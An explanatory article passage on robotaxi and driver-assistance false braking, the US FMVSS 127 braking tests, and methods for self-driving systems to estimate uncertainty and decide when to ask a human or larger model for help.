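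Robotaxis with cameras, lidar and radar also brake needlessly. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch published injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator. The records cover test drivers, who sit at the wheel of Waymo's and Zoox's cars during trials. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

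BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes Zoox cars stopping for road debris that wasn't there, and at least two Waymo incidents with no clear cause. In other cases, Zoox cars stopped abruptly because the whole automated system shut down. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path, which was presumably the right decision. Neither account connects any of the injuries to shadows.

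Waymo answered that safety is its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with people at the wheel. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that there were few injuries for the distance covered. Both replies are fair, but you can't tell from injuries per mile which stops were necessary.

### The American tests for false braking

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. It also limits false braking and includes two tests for it. According to the text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* as of August 2026, the car travels at 80 km/h in daylight in both tests.

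In the first test, the car drives over a steel plate, the kind road crews lay over trenches, that is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, it drives through a 4.5-metre gap between two stationary dummy vehicles. Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake pedal, using enough force to slow the car at about 0.4 g when they do. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's braking alone would produce.

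The steel plate is a sensible choice because it is flat and harmless but reflects radar strongly. But a car could pass the test while slowing noticeably for the plate. The limit of 0.25 g is about 2.5 metres per second squared, and braking just below it for two seconds takes almost 18 km/h off the car's speed.

The test conditions also leave out most of what makes a dark patch hard to identify, so a car can pass both tests and still brake for a tree's shadow. The surface must be dry and uniform, without large cracks or dips. The car can't pass under a bridge or overhead sign, and no other stationary object may stand within 7.4 metres of either side of its path, which rules out nearby roadside trees. Testers don't drive towards or away from a low sun.

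The rest of the standard pushes developers towards lower thresholds. The car must not touch the dummy vehicle or pedestrian in any of the collision tests, and approach speeds reach 100 km/h in the vehicle tests. In NHTSA (2024), the regulator's explanation of the original rule, carmakers object that this will force cars to brake before their systems have confirmed a hazard. NHTSA answers that well-designed systems shouldn't activate falsely, that better road-shape detection or redundant sensors can help, and that carmakers remain responsible for any defects.

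The carmakers asked NHTSA to let cars touch the target at up to 10 km/h, but the agency refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The change would have given cars very little extra time to check a detection. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs only 0.55 metres to slow from 10 km/h to a stop, and at 80 km/h it covers that distance in a fortieth of a second. An industry proposal to allow contact with pedestrian dummies at up to 25 km/h in the faster tests would have added about a quarter of a second at 50 km/h. NHTSA rejected it because it considers hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

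The standard also forbids a control that switches AEB off, with narrow exceptions such as police cars and towing. An owner whose car brakes for shadows would have to wait for a software update, so the two modest false-braking tests are a weak point in an otherwise strict rule.

Most manufacturers must comply by September 1, 2029, and small ones a year later. The main carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case is on hold. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both deadlines by two years, to 2031 and 2032. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA makes the change final. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency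 Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA also asks the public and the industry for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

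## How a system can estimate its own uncertainty

A car can ask a person about a dark patch only if its software marks the patch as doubtful. It won't ask if the detector gives a shadow a pothole score of 0.98 or a real pothole a score of 0.02, so it will brake for the shadow and drive on at the pothole.

A model can give a high score to a patch unlike any it learned from. Many detectors add up the learned cues for "pothole" into one number, *z*, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose a model relies on darkness, and typical potholes in its training data have a *z* of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. A shadow darker than any of them might have a *z* of 4, which gives 0.98. The score rises even though the patch is less like the training examples, because the formula doesn't measure how similar the patch is to them.

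### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among many detections with a score of 0.8, about 80 percent should be real. Developers check this by grouping labelled detections by score and counting the correct ones in each group. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patches that a detector reported as potholes.

| Average score | Detections | Real potholes | Share that are real | Gap (points) |
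|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 90 | 45% | 10 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 15 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 |

This detector is overconfident in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group, is 14 points. Engineers call this weighted average the expected calibration error.

A calibrated model can still be useless. If 17 percent of the patches on a street are potholes, a model that gives every patch a score of 0.17 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the potholes from the other patches.

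Calibration can also fail when the roads change. A pothole score of 0.95 for every dark patch would be exactly right on the training streets in the earlier example, where 95 percent of dark patches were potholes, but 19 times too high on the tree-lined street.

### Unclear scenes and missing experience

A model's uncertainty can come from the scene (aleatoric uncertainty) or from gaps in its training (epistemic uncertainty). More training data can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, but it can't remove noise from the observation itself.

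A half-metre patch 30 metres away fills only 1.6 pixels, so the model's uncertainty about it is mainly aleatoric. More images of such smudges would teach the model how often they are potholes, but not whether this one is. Driving closer helps because the patch then fills more pixels. A model trained only on asphalt has epistemic uncertainty about red brick, even in a sharp, close view. Labelled images of brick roads will reduce that uncertainty, but driving closer won't.

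A detector can learn to estimate the aleatoric part. For each measurement of a box, such as its distance, the model outputs a prediction μ and a variance σ². If the true value is *y*, training minimises

½ · [(*y* − μ)² / σ² + ln σ²]

A larger variance σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction but increases the second term of the loss. The total loss is lowest when σ² equals the typical squared error, so the model learns to output large variances for the kinds of object it usually locates inaccurately.

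*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method in SIGMA, a system that lets a car query a larger AI model in the cloud. They tested the detector on KITTI, a standard collection of street scenes, and measured error as one minus the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, seen from above. The average error rose from 0.129 for the boxes with the lowest predicted uncertainty to 0.488 for those with the highest. Predicted uncertainty tracked error less closely for individual boxes, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

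Because the model learns these variances from its training data, they can be as wrong as its other outputs on an unfamiliar surface.

### Rescaling the scores

The easiest remedy is to correct the scores after training. Developers set aside some labelled images, make a table like the one above, and replace each score with the share of detections at that score that were real, so 0.95 becomes 0.80. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never slopes downwards, so a detection with a higher raw score never ends up below one with a lower raw score.

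Correcting the detector's confidence scores makes them more accurate but doesn't help it tell patches apart. If a shadow scored higher than a pothole before the correction, it can't score lower afterwards. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on street images with artificial fog. Isotonic regression cut one measure of calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made the detector place its boxes less accurately.

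### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several models on the same image and compares their scores. Suppose five models give a dark patch pothole scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Scores of 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 and 0.64 would have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.014. The wide spread suggests epistemic uncertainty, because the training data allowed different answers, while the narrow spread suggests that the patch itself is ambiguous.

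Vassilev and colleagues tested an ensemble of five detectors in simulated approaches to a stop sign at 30 mph. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop comfortably, and the researchers required an average score of at least 0.75 by that point. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather, the average was still close to zero at that distance and passed 0.75 only within the last 13.55 metres. The detectors' scores spread widely as the car approached, but that warning came too late for a comfortable stop.

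An ensemble can't reveal a failure that all its models share, as happened with a stop sign whose colours and texture had been altered. Between 34.55 and 31.55 metres, the average score fell from about 0.65 to 0.15, and the spread narrowed because all the models gave the sign low scores. An alarm triggered by disagreement would therefore have become less likely to sound as detection failed. The models were all trained on the same photo collection, COCO, which may have led them to make similar mistakes.

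Running an ensemble of five models also takes roughly five times the computing power of running one, and the car's computer may have to process ten or more images a second.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

The software can also check whether an input resembles the training data. It can measure how far the model's internal representation of an image is from those of stored examples, or it can treat a low confidence score as a sign that the object is unfamiliar.

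Chen and colleagues used confidence scores to screen for unknown objects in SIGMA. They generated images of 49 kinds of object in a driving simulator and trained the car's detector on 38 of those kinds. They used five of the remaining kinds to choose a confidence threshold and the other six to test it. They chose 0.8, which maximised the share of unknown objects scoring below the threshold plus the share of known objects scoring above it.

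| | Known objects correctly accepted | Unknown objects correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Images used to choose the threshold | 83% | 71% |
| Test images | 89% | 61% |

In the test, the screening passed 39 percent of the unknown objects as familiar, and these are the confident errors it was meant to catch. The unknown objects included rubbish bins and vending machines, and the researchers had removed images in which objects were partly hidden, so the results may not carry over to distant dark patches. The screening also can't flag an object if the detector draws no box around it.

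False alarms are also a problem. If 1 in 100 objects on a real street were unknown and the test rates held there, then among 10,000 objects the software would flag 61 of the 100 unknown ones and 1,089 of the 9,900 known ones. Only about 5 percent of the alarms would be correct. To avoid sending every flagged object to the cloud, SIGMA separately checks whether the answer would improve the car's route.

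### Disagreement between sensors or frames

A mismatch between the camera and the lidar can also signal uncertainty. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that compares the object lists from the two sensors. It uses the car's speed, steering angle and size to calculate a safety zone around the car and in its direction of travel. It then checks whether the objects listed in that zone match, allowing for set tolerances, and raises a warning if they don't. The team tested the monitor on a model car in a laboratory and gave no error rates.

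A mismatch between the camera and lidar shows that at least one sensor's output is wrong, but not which one. The two would disagree about many distant holes as well as many shadows, so the warning would do little to distinguish holes from shadows. If both sensors miss a hazard, there is no warning.

Scores that jump between frames also indicate uncertainty. In one of Vassilev and colleagues' simulations, with a partly hidden road sign on a rainy night, the average score rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then dropped to 0.55 at 13.55 metres. A score normally rises as an object gets closer, so software could treat such a drop as a warning, although a fixed shadow may never trigger it.

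### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use a version that would work like this for dark patches:

1. Collect *N* labelled patches that were not in the training data, and choose an acceptable error rate ε.
2. For each patch, subtract the score that the model gave the true label from 1. A large result means that the model gave the right answer a low score.
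3. Sort the results from smallest to largest. Let *q* be the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. For each new patch, output every label with a score of at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are 99 calibration patches and ε is 0.1. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th result is 0.70, the software outputs every label that scores at least 0.30.

| | Pothole | Shadow | Tar repair | Output | Response |
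|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.05 | shadow, pothole | ask |
| Patch B | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | shadow | drive on |

Patch A triggers a question because the set contains both "shadow" and "pothole", which require different responses. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have reported a pothole without indicating uncertainty.

The method works even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. If a new patch comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration patches, its result in step 2 is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when combined with theirs. That result therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no larger than *q*, and if it is no larger, the set contains the true label.

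A stricter target makes the car ask more questions. With ε at 0.01, *q* is the largest of the 99 results. If that is 0.96, the system includes every label scoring at least 0.04, so both patches produce all three labels and the car asks about both. With ε at 0.001, the formula requires a 100th result, which doesn't exist, so the only safe output is every label every time. The developer would need at least 999 calibration patches to avoid this.

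The guarantee also applies to the average over all patches, not to each type. If 5 percent of the dark patches on a street are potholes, a system could include the right label for 95 percent of the harmless patches and none of the potholes, and still include it for 90.25 percent of all patches. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this problem on medical images. Developers can calibrate each type separately if they have enough labelled examples. Ries and colleagues found that doing so for box positions on driving images increased the share of boxes within the predicted margins, with almost no loss of precision.

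### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots that use a language model to choose their next step. For example, a person might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model lists possible steps and scores them, and conformal prediction uses the scores to narrow the list. If more than one step remains, the robot asks the person.

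In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, but the model was given only some of those preferences. The target success rate was 75 percent. The robot succeeded in 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent without help, but it asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials.

The guarantee assumes that the robot's description of its surroundings is correct and that the person answers faithfully. A car's perception system can violate the first assumption by mislabeling a shadow as a pothole before the planner evaluates its options.

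Later studies addressed tasks with many steps, where each action changes what the robot sees next. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, tested software that follows written directions through scanned buildings. Standard calibration treats every step as a separate example. With this method, one navigation model's sets of possible moves included the right move 85.4 percent of the time in unfamiliar buildings, below the 90 percent target. Calibrating on the worst step of each route raised this to 96.5 percent, but the average set grew from 2.6 to 6.7 moves.

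The researchers then let the same model query a simulated helper that was always right. The model reached its destination on 71.2 percent of routes without help, 91.1 percent when it queried the helper 32.3 percent of the time, and 98.8 percent when it did so 68.7 percent of the time.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold by counting failures of whole tasks. In simulations with three robot models and four sets of tasks, their method met or exceeded the target success rate in 11 of 12 cases. The table compares ways of choosing when one of the models should ask a separately trained expert program for help.

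| When the robot asks | Tasks completed | Decisions with a question |
|---|---|---|
| never | 62.8% | 0% |
| at random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| when the view is far from its stored examples | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| when a learned predictor expects a large error | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The learned predictor did much better than asking questions at random times at the same rate, so the timing of the questions matters. Asking about unfamiliar views led to more questions and fewer completed tasks than using the predictor. A robot can handle some unfamiliar scenes correctly and make mistakes in familiar ones.

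Another way to reduce questions is to train the model to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (2025) does this for language models that plan robot tasks, and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. Even so, the question rates in these studies are far too high for a car. A robot arm can wait for an answer at every other step, but at that rate a car that checks the road ten times a second would ask five questions a second.

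### Calibrated by day, used at night

Conformal guarantees require the calibration data and the data in use to be exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Distribution shift breaks this requirement.

Taylor and colleagues tested a related method, conformal risk control, on road scenes. The method picks a confidence threshold that should keep the average share of missed objects within a budget, here 20 percent. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the system missed 28 to 36 percent of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought misses back within budget but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, that is at least 430 false alarms a second, too many for a driver or remote assistant to answer questions about them all.

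The results in daytime bad weather were better. On a smaller collection of images with fog, rain, snow and sand, using a separate threshold for each condition kept misses between 18.8 and 19.4 percent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1 percent in fog. But the car has to identify the weather to choose the right threshold, and the team's camera-based weather estimators couldn't reliably identify fog.

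A shift can also make a system too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method for predicting where vehicles will go, with a target of including the true path 90 percent of the time. After calibration on traffic moving slower than 5 metres per second, its predictions included the true path of faster vehicles 99.8 percent of the time, because fast traffic moves in straighter lines. A car that asked a human for help whenever its predictions were too broad would ask more often than necessary on fast roads. Calibrating on fast traffic and then driving in slow traffic would probably make the predictions too narrow, which is more dangerous.

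Calibration data from the new conditions can restore the guarantee, but someone has to collect and label it first. Until then, the car may be unable to detect that its stated error rate is out of date.

Taylor and colleagues also propose letting developers choose how many false alarms, λ, to accept for each missed object they avoid. The software then keeps a detection when its estimated probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). This is the earlier braking rule, with λ as the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. The rule depends on calibrated probabilities, which are hardest to obtain on unfamiliar roads.

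## When asking a human is worth the delay

Asking a person about a doubtful patch takes time and somebody's attention. The earlier braking rule compared two choices: driving on, which costs *p* · C_hit on average, and stopping, which costs (1 − *p*) · C_stop. Asking is a third choice, with an average cost of

*q* + *p* · *a* · C_hit + (1 − *p*) · *b* · C_stop

Here *p* is still the probability that the hazard is real, and *q* is the cost of the delay and the staff. The person mistakes a real hazard for a clear road with probability *a*, and a clear road for a hazard with probability *b*.

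Suppose, as before, that a missed hazard counts as 100 units of harm and a needless stop as 2. Let *q* be 0.5 and *b* be 0.05. The table compares a careful helper, who wrongly reports a clear road for 2 percent of hazards, with a careless one, who does so for 20 percent.

| Chance of a hazard | Drive on | Stop | Ask the careful helper | Ask the careless helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
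| 2% | 2.00 | 1.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 17% | 17.00 | 1.66 | 0.92 | 3.98 |
| 60% | 60.00 | 0.80 | 1.74 | 12.54 |

With the careful helper, asking is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.6 and 36 percent. Below that range the car should drive on, and above it the car should stop. With the careless helper, the range narrows to about 0.75 to 6.4 percent. The lower limit hardly moves because, when *p* is that low, there are few real hazards for the helper to miss.

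Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer set out the two limits for that decision in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), which *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) cites.

If a pothole would only bend a wheel rim (a harm score of 10), asking the careful helper is worth the delay when the chance of a pothole is between about 6 and 67 percent. The dark patch, with a 17 percent chance, falls well inside that range.

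These results depend heavily on *q*. Asking reduces expected harm the most when the hazard probability is about 2 percent, where driving on and stopping do equal expected harm. Even at that probability, asking is not worthwhile if *q* exceeds about 1.8. A *q* of 0.5 means that waiting for an answer does a quarter of the harm of a needless stop. That is plausible if the car can slow gently or wait at the kerb, but not if it has to wait in a busy lane.

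### The time budget

Braking gently from 50 km/h, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres. If an answer takes ten seconds and the car keeps its speed while it waits, it travels another 139 metres, so it would have to ask 171 metres before the patch. The table gives this distance for other speeds and for a much faster answer.

| Speed | Answer in 2 seconds | Answer in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
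| 10 km/h | 7 m | 29 m |
| 30 km/h | 28 m | 95 m |
| 50 km/h | 60 m | 171 m |
| 100 km/h | 184 m | 406 m |

At 171 metres, a half-metre hole is about a twentieth of a pixel tall, even through the longer lens in the pothole examples, so the car can't see it yet to ask about it. If the car first notices the patch at 30 metres, it can wait ten seconds for an answer without slowing only if it is going no faster than about 10 km/h. Cars therefore have to ask most such questions at low speed or from a standstill. Ten seconds is an assumed response time, and Senator Markey's office (2026) found that response times vary significantly between American operators.

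The answer may also be out of date when it arrives. In *LAVQA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) list driving questions whose safe answer can change during the delay, such as whether a gap in traffic is long enough for a left turn. In their simulation of merging, a program acting as the remote operator caused a collision in every trial when it ignored delays of 200 to 400 milliseconds. When it used the collision risk predicted for the moment its answer would take effect, collisions fell to 16 percent of trials at 200 milliseconds, but only to 66 percent at 400. Real answers take longer than 400 milliseconds. According to The Verge, Waymo puts the network delay alone at about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad.

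When a car can't identify a dark patch, "Is this a shadow?" is a safer question to ask a human than "Can I steer around it now?" A hole will still be there ten seconds later, but traffic moves, so an answer about steering may be out of date by the time the car receives it. The car can check the traffic itself when it is ready to move.

Delay is a reason to choose remote assistance over remote driving. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help at road works, cites a warning from earlier research that it would be unsafe to make a remote person take over a fast-moving car within seconds. According to the study, delays should matter less in remote assistance, because the car keeps control of its speed and brakes.

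### What to do while waiting

A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a doubtful patch of road 30 metres ahead should start braking as it sends the question to a human. If it brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared, it stops just short of the patch after 4.2 seconds. If the answer takes ten seconds, the car stands still for the remaining 5.8 seconds.

After 1.8 seconds of braking, the car is 10 metres from the patch and has better lidar readings. If these are enough to identify the patch, the car can withdraw the question and drive on. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar sequence for remote driving, in which the car notifies the operator while it is already manoeuvring towards a minimal risk condition.

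The car also has to choose where to wait. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of driverless cars that avoided a collision by stopping but obstructed other people. San Francisco's transport agency, for example, recorded repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes that blocked buses and streetcars. Both *q* and C_stop are higher in lanes like these than on an empty street. A car that can reach a parking bay or a quiet side street before the patch should wait there.

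A car that asks for help may not get an answer. Brettin and colleagues describe a car that calls for help at a construction site its normal driving software can't handle, then loses its connection halfway through. They propose allowing remote help only where the car can still reach a minimal risk condition without the connection, using a system built for that purpose. So before a car asks about a dark patch, it needs a default plan, such as staying stopped or taking another street. It also needs to check answers that arrive late. Xie and colleagues designed software that rejects commands that are out of date or that the car can't physically carry out.

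### Questions that can't change the plan

A question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what the car does. Decision theorists measure a question's usefulness by its value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice now minus the expected loss from the best choice after hearing the answer. In this example, a perfect answer would remove all the harm, so its value is the expected loss from driving on or from stopping, whichever is lower. At a hazard probability of 0.2 percent, that value is 0.2 units, which is less than the 0.5 units lost by asking, so even an infallible person isn't worth asking.

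At high hazard probabilities, the limit comes from the helper's mistakes. Suppose the careless helper calls a patch clear. The probability that it is a hazard anyway is

*p* · *a* / (*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *b*))

If *p* was 17 percent before the question, a reassuring answer lowers it only to about 4 percent. That is still above the 2 percent limit for braking, so the car should stop whatever the helper says. Asking this helper is pointless whenever *p* is above about 9 percent, even if it causes no delay. For the careful helper, the cutoff is about 49 percent.

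A car doesn't need to ask a human when every possible answer leads to the same action. If conformal prediction returns the set "shadow, tar repair" for a patch of road, the car can drive on without knowing which it is. It can also drive on if the patch lies outside the path of its wheels. If the set contains "shadow" and "pothole", asking is worthwhile only if the car can't easily steer around the patch within its lane.

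### SIGMA's rule for asking the cloud

The SIGMA system of Chen and colleagues estimates the value of an answer before it sends a request to the cloud. It starts with a cautious picture of the scene, in which unidentified objects count as obstacles. The planner finds the best path through this scene and gives it a cost, *J*, which rises if the car leaves its intended route or has to steer and brake a lot. The software then generates plausible versions of the scene, shifting the objects within the detector's estimated margin of error, and plans a path through each. The average relative saving is the expected planning gain:

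gain = average of (*J*_cautious − *J*_version) / *J*_cautious

The car subtracts a penalty for the request and for the expected delay from the gain from asking a human. It sends the request only if the result exceeds a threshold and the reply should arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. If the reply is late or contains an impossible path, the car keeps its own plan. When several cars ask at once, the cloud first handles the requests with the highest net gain per second of response time.

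In a simulator, the researchers compared SIGMA with a car that never used the cloud and one that queried it on a fixed schedule. On a 110-metre route with seven familiar vehicles and four unfamiliar objects, the car that queried every 5 seconds made four requests, while SIGMA made two. SIGMA also finished faster, averaging 22.35 seconds compared with 24.09. Changing the fixed interval to 5.5 seconds cut the scheduled car's average to 23.53 seconds, so its performance depended partly on lucky timing.

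A slower test varied the number of unfamiliar objects. The table gives average finish times in seconds, counting only successful runs.

| Unfamiliar objects | No cloud | Fixed schedule | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.47 | 42.31 | 43.00 |
| 1 | 48.05 | 44.02 | 44.86 |
| 2 | 55.36 | 47.60 | 45.44 |

SIGMA was slightly slower than the fixed schedule when there were zero or one unfamiliar objects, and faster when there were two. Its success rate stayed close to 100 percent throughout, and with two unfamiliar objects it was more than 6 percent higher than the next best method's. The largest time saving came at a crossroads with a slow-moving truck of an unfamiliar type. SIGMA made an extra request while following the truck, overtook it, and finished in 17.28 seconds. The car on the fixed schedule stayed behind the truck and took 23.40 seconds.

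The car had an unusually good helper in these tests. The cloud model was trained on all 49 kinds of object, including those unfamiliar to the car, and the design assumes that any reply that arrives in time is reliable. These conditions amount to setting *a* and *b* close to zero in the three-way comparison.

The formula for the gain also undervalues answers that reveal danger. If an answer would reveal an obstacle in the car's path, the planning cost goes up and the gain is negative, even though the answer might prevent a crash. A full value-of-information calculation would count that benefit. For dark patches, a rule like SIGMA's would therefore be better at asking when the car mistakes a shadow for a pothole than when it mistakes a pothole for a shadow.

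### Asking a drone for a better view

An off-road vehicle can face similar uncertainty about whether tall grass hides a rock. In *When to Ask for Help*, Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026) let a small ground vehicle request a map from a drone. The vehicle's planner generates 128 candidate paths at a time and estimates the probability of getting through on each, using an occupancy grid that stores the probability that each cell is blocked. If the average probability of getting through stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the software recalculates it twice, first treating the uncertain cells on those paths as almost certainly free and then as almost certainly blocked. It sends the drone only if one of these recalculations raises the average enough and the request passes several further checks.

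Suppose a path crosses three uncertain stretches, each with a 50 percent chance of being blocked. The chance of getting through is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If the drone could show that each stretch was 95 percent likely to be free, the chance of getting through would rise to 86 percent, so requesting that information looks worthwhile. But if there is also a 95 percent chance that a tree blocks the path, the same information would raise the chance of getting through only from 0.6 to 4 percent. The three stretches are just as uncertain as before, but resolving that uncertainty would barely help.

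The researchers ran 180 simulated trips with each of four strategies, on routes between 99 and 563 metres long. Average times again include only the trips that reached the goal.

| Strategy | Trips that reached the goal | Drone flight (s) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no drone | 167 | – | 353.7 |
| drone on request | 178 | 31.5 | 322.6 |
| drone maps continuously | 179 | 256.1 | 256.1 |
| drone surveys the route first | 180 | 128.3 | 383.6 |

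Requesting the drone selectively cut flight time by 87.7 percent compared with continuous mapping, and only one fewer trip succeeded. But continuous mapping gave the shortest trips, so the best strategy depends on how scarce drone time is. Requesting the drone helped mainly on the longest route, where all 60 trips succeeded, compared with 48 without a drone. On the middle route, 58 trips succeeded with the drone on request and 59 without a drone.

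The simulated drone returned perfect maps. In field tests, the vehicle made eight requests but received only six maps because network problems blocked the other two. It resumed driving after receiving each one. That is encouraging, but six maps are too few to estimate how often such help would fail.

Neither SIGMA nor the off-road vehicle asks a human. Their helpers don't get distracted or tired, and the studies don't measure how well a person would judge the same scene. Both studies are good evidence for choosing questions by their effect on the plan, but weak evidence about how much a remote assistant would help.

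### From rejecting a case to choosing an expert

The simplest way for software to ask for help is a reject option, which lets a classifier decline to choose a label when its confidence is too low. This treats all low-confidence cases alike, whether or not a human could do better.

*Predict Responsibly* (2017) extended the idea to learning to defer, in which the model can either answer or pass the case to another decision-maker. Training minimises the errors of the combined system, so the model can learn to pass on cases that suit the other decision-maker. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two functions, one to predict the label and one to decide whether to use that prediction or the expert's. They point out that the expert may have information the model lacks.

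The difference between a reject option and learning to defer matters for dark patches. When a pothole 30 metres away covers 1.6 pixels, a remote assistant sees the same 1.6 pixels. If the person can only guess, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and with the earlier costs, asking is never the best choice, whatever the hazard probability. A car with a reject option would still ask, because its confidence score is low. With learning to defer, the car could learn from past answers that people don't help with distant smudges but do help with a sharp image of an unfamiliar brick road.

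Learning when to ask a human requires records of people's answers and whether they were right, and those records can go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, and cites a method that accounts for their fatigue. A system that learned from rested staff could ask too many questions late in a shift.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used simulated missions to train software to predict how much progress a robot would make on its own and how much a person's help would add. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while checking its object labels. Each person did one ten-minute session without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from the trained software. The fixed rule asked for help when the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored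 nothing new for 10.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy asked less often, and each question helped more. Participants reported the lowest workload with it, although they didn't trust the robot significantly more. Most of them were novices, and a robot stuck in a field can wait much more safely than a car in traffic, so the result is better evidence for the method than for how often a car should ask.

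### Asking a larger model first

A larger AI model could answer before a person does. It may be quicker and cheaper, and it doesn't take staff away from other cars. Suppose asking the model costs 0.1 instead of 0.5, but it calls 10 percent of hazards clear and 10 percent of clear roads hazardous. With the same harm scores as before, the best choices are:

| Chance of a hazard | Best choice |
|---|---|
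| below 0.3% | drive on |
| 0.3% to 3.8% | ask the larger model |
| 3.8% to 36% | ask the careful person |
| above 36% | stop |

For unlikely hazards, asking the model is better than asking a person because the shorter delay matters more than a few extra missed hazards. As the hazard becomes more likely, the misses come to matter more than the time saved. A car could also ask the model first and a person only if the model's answer is uncertain, but then it has to wait for both in difficult cases.

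Having the model refer cases to a person works only if it refers the right ones. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions when set to reason for longer. The researchers' method calculates how much an answer should improve the result. In household planning tasks, it asked a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, and satisfied users' preferences 13 to 15 percent better. The tasks involved ambiguous requests rather than road images, but the results suggest that a developer should calculate when to call a person instead of leaving the decision to the model.

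The larger model may also repeat the car's mistake. If both were trained on images in which dark patches were usually potholes, the larger model's answer adds little. A developer should therefore measure the larger model's error rates on the doubtful patches the car would send it, because it could be much more accurate on average on ordinary road images.

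## How drivers and remote staff answer a car's question

A driver at the wheel has a better view than remote staff and no network delay, but may not have been watching the road. Remote staff are on duty to answer, but they know nothing about the scene until the request arrives.

### The driver at the wheel

The driver of a car with driver assistance should already be supervising it, so the car doesn't usually ask its question in words, and the driver answers with the pedals. When Teslas slowed for no visible reason, most of the owners who complained to NHTSA pressed the accelerator, in effect answering that the road was clear. A driver who brakes for a pothole that the software missed is answering that the road isn't clear. Both responses depend on the driver noticing the problem in time.

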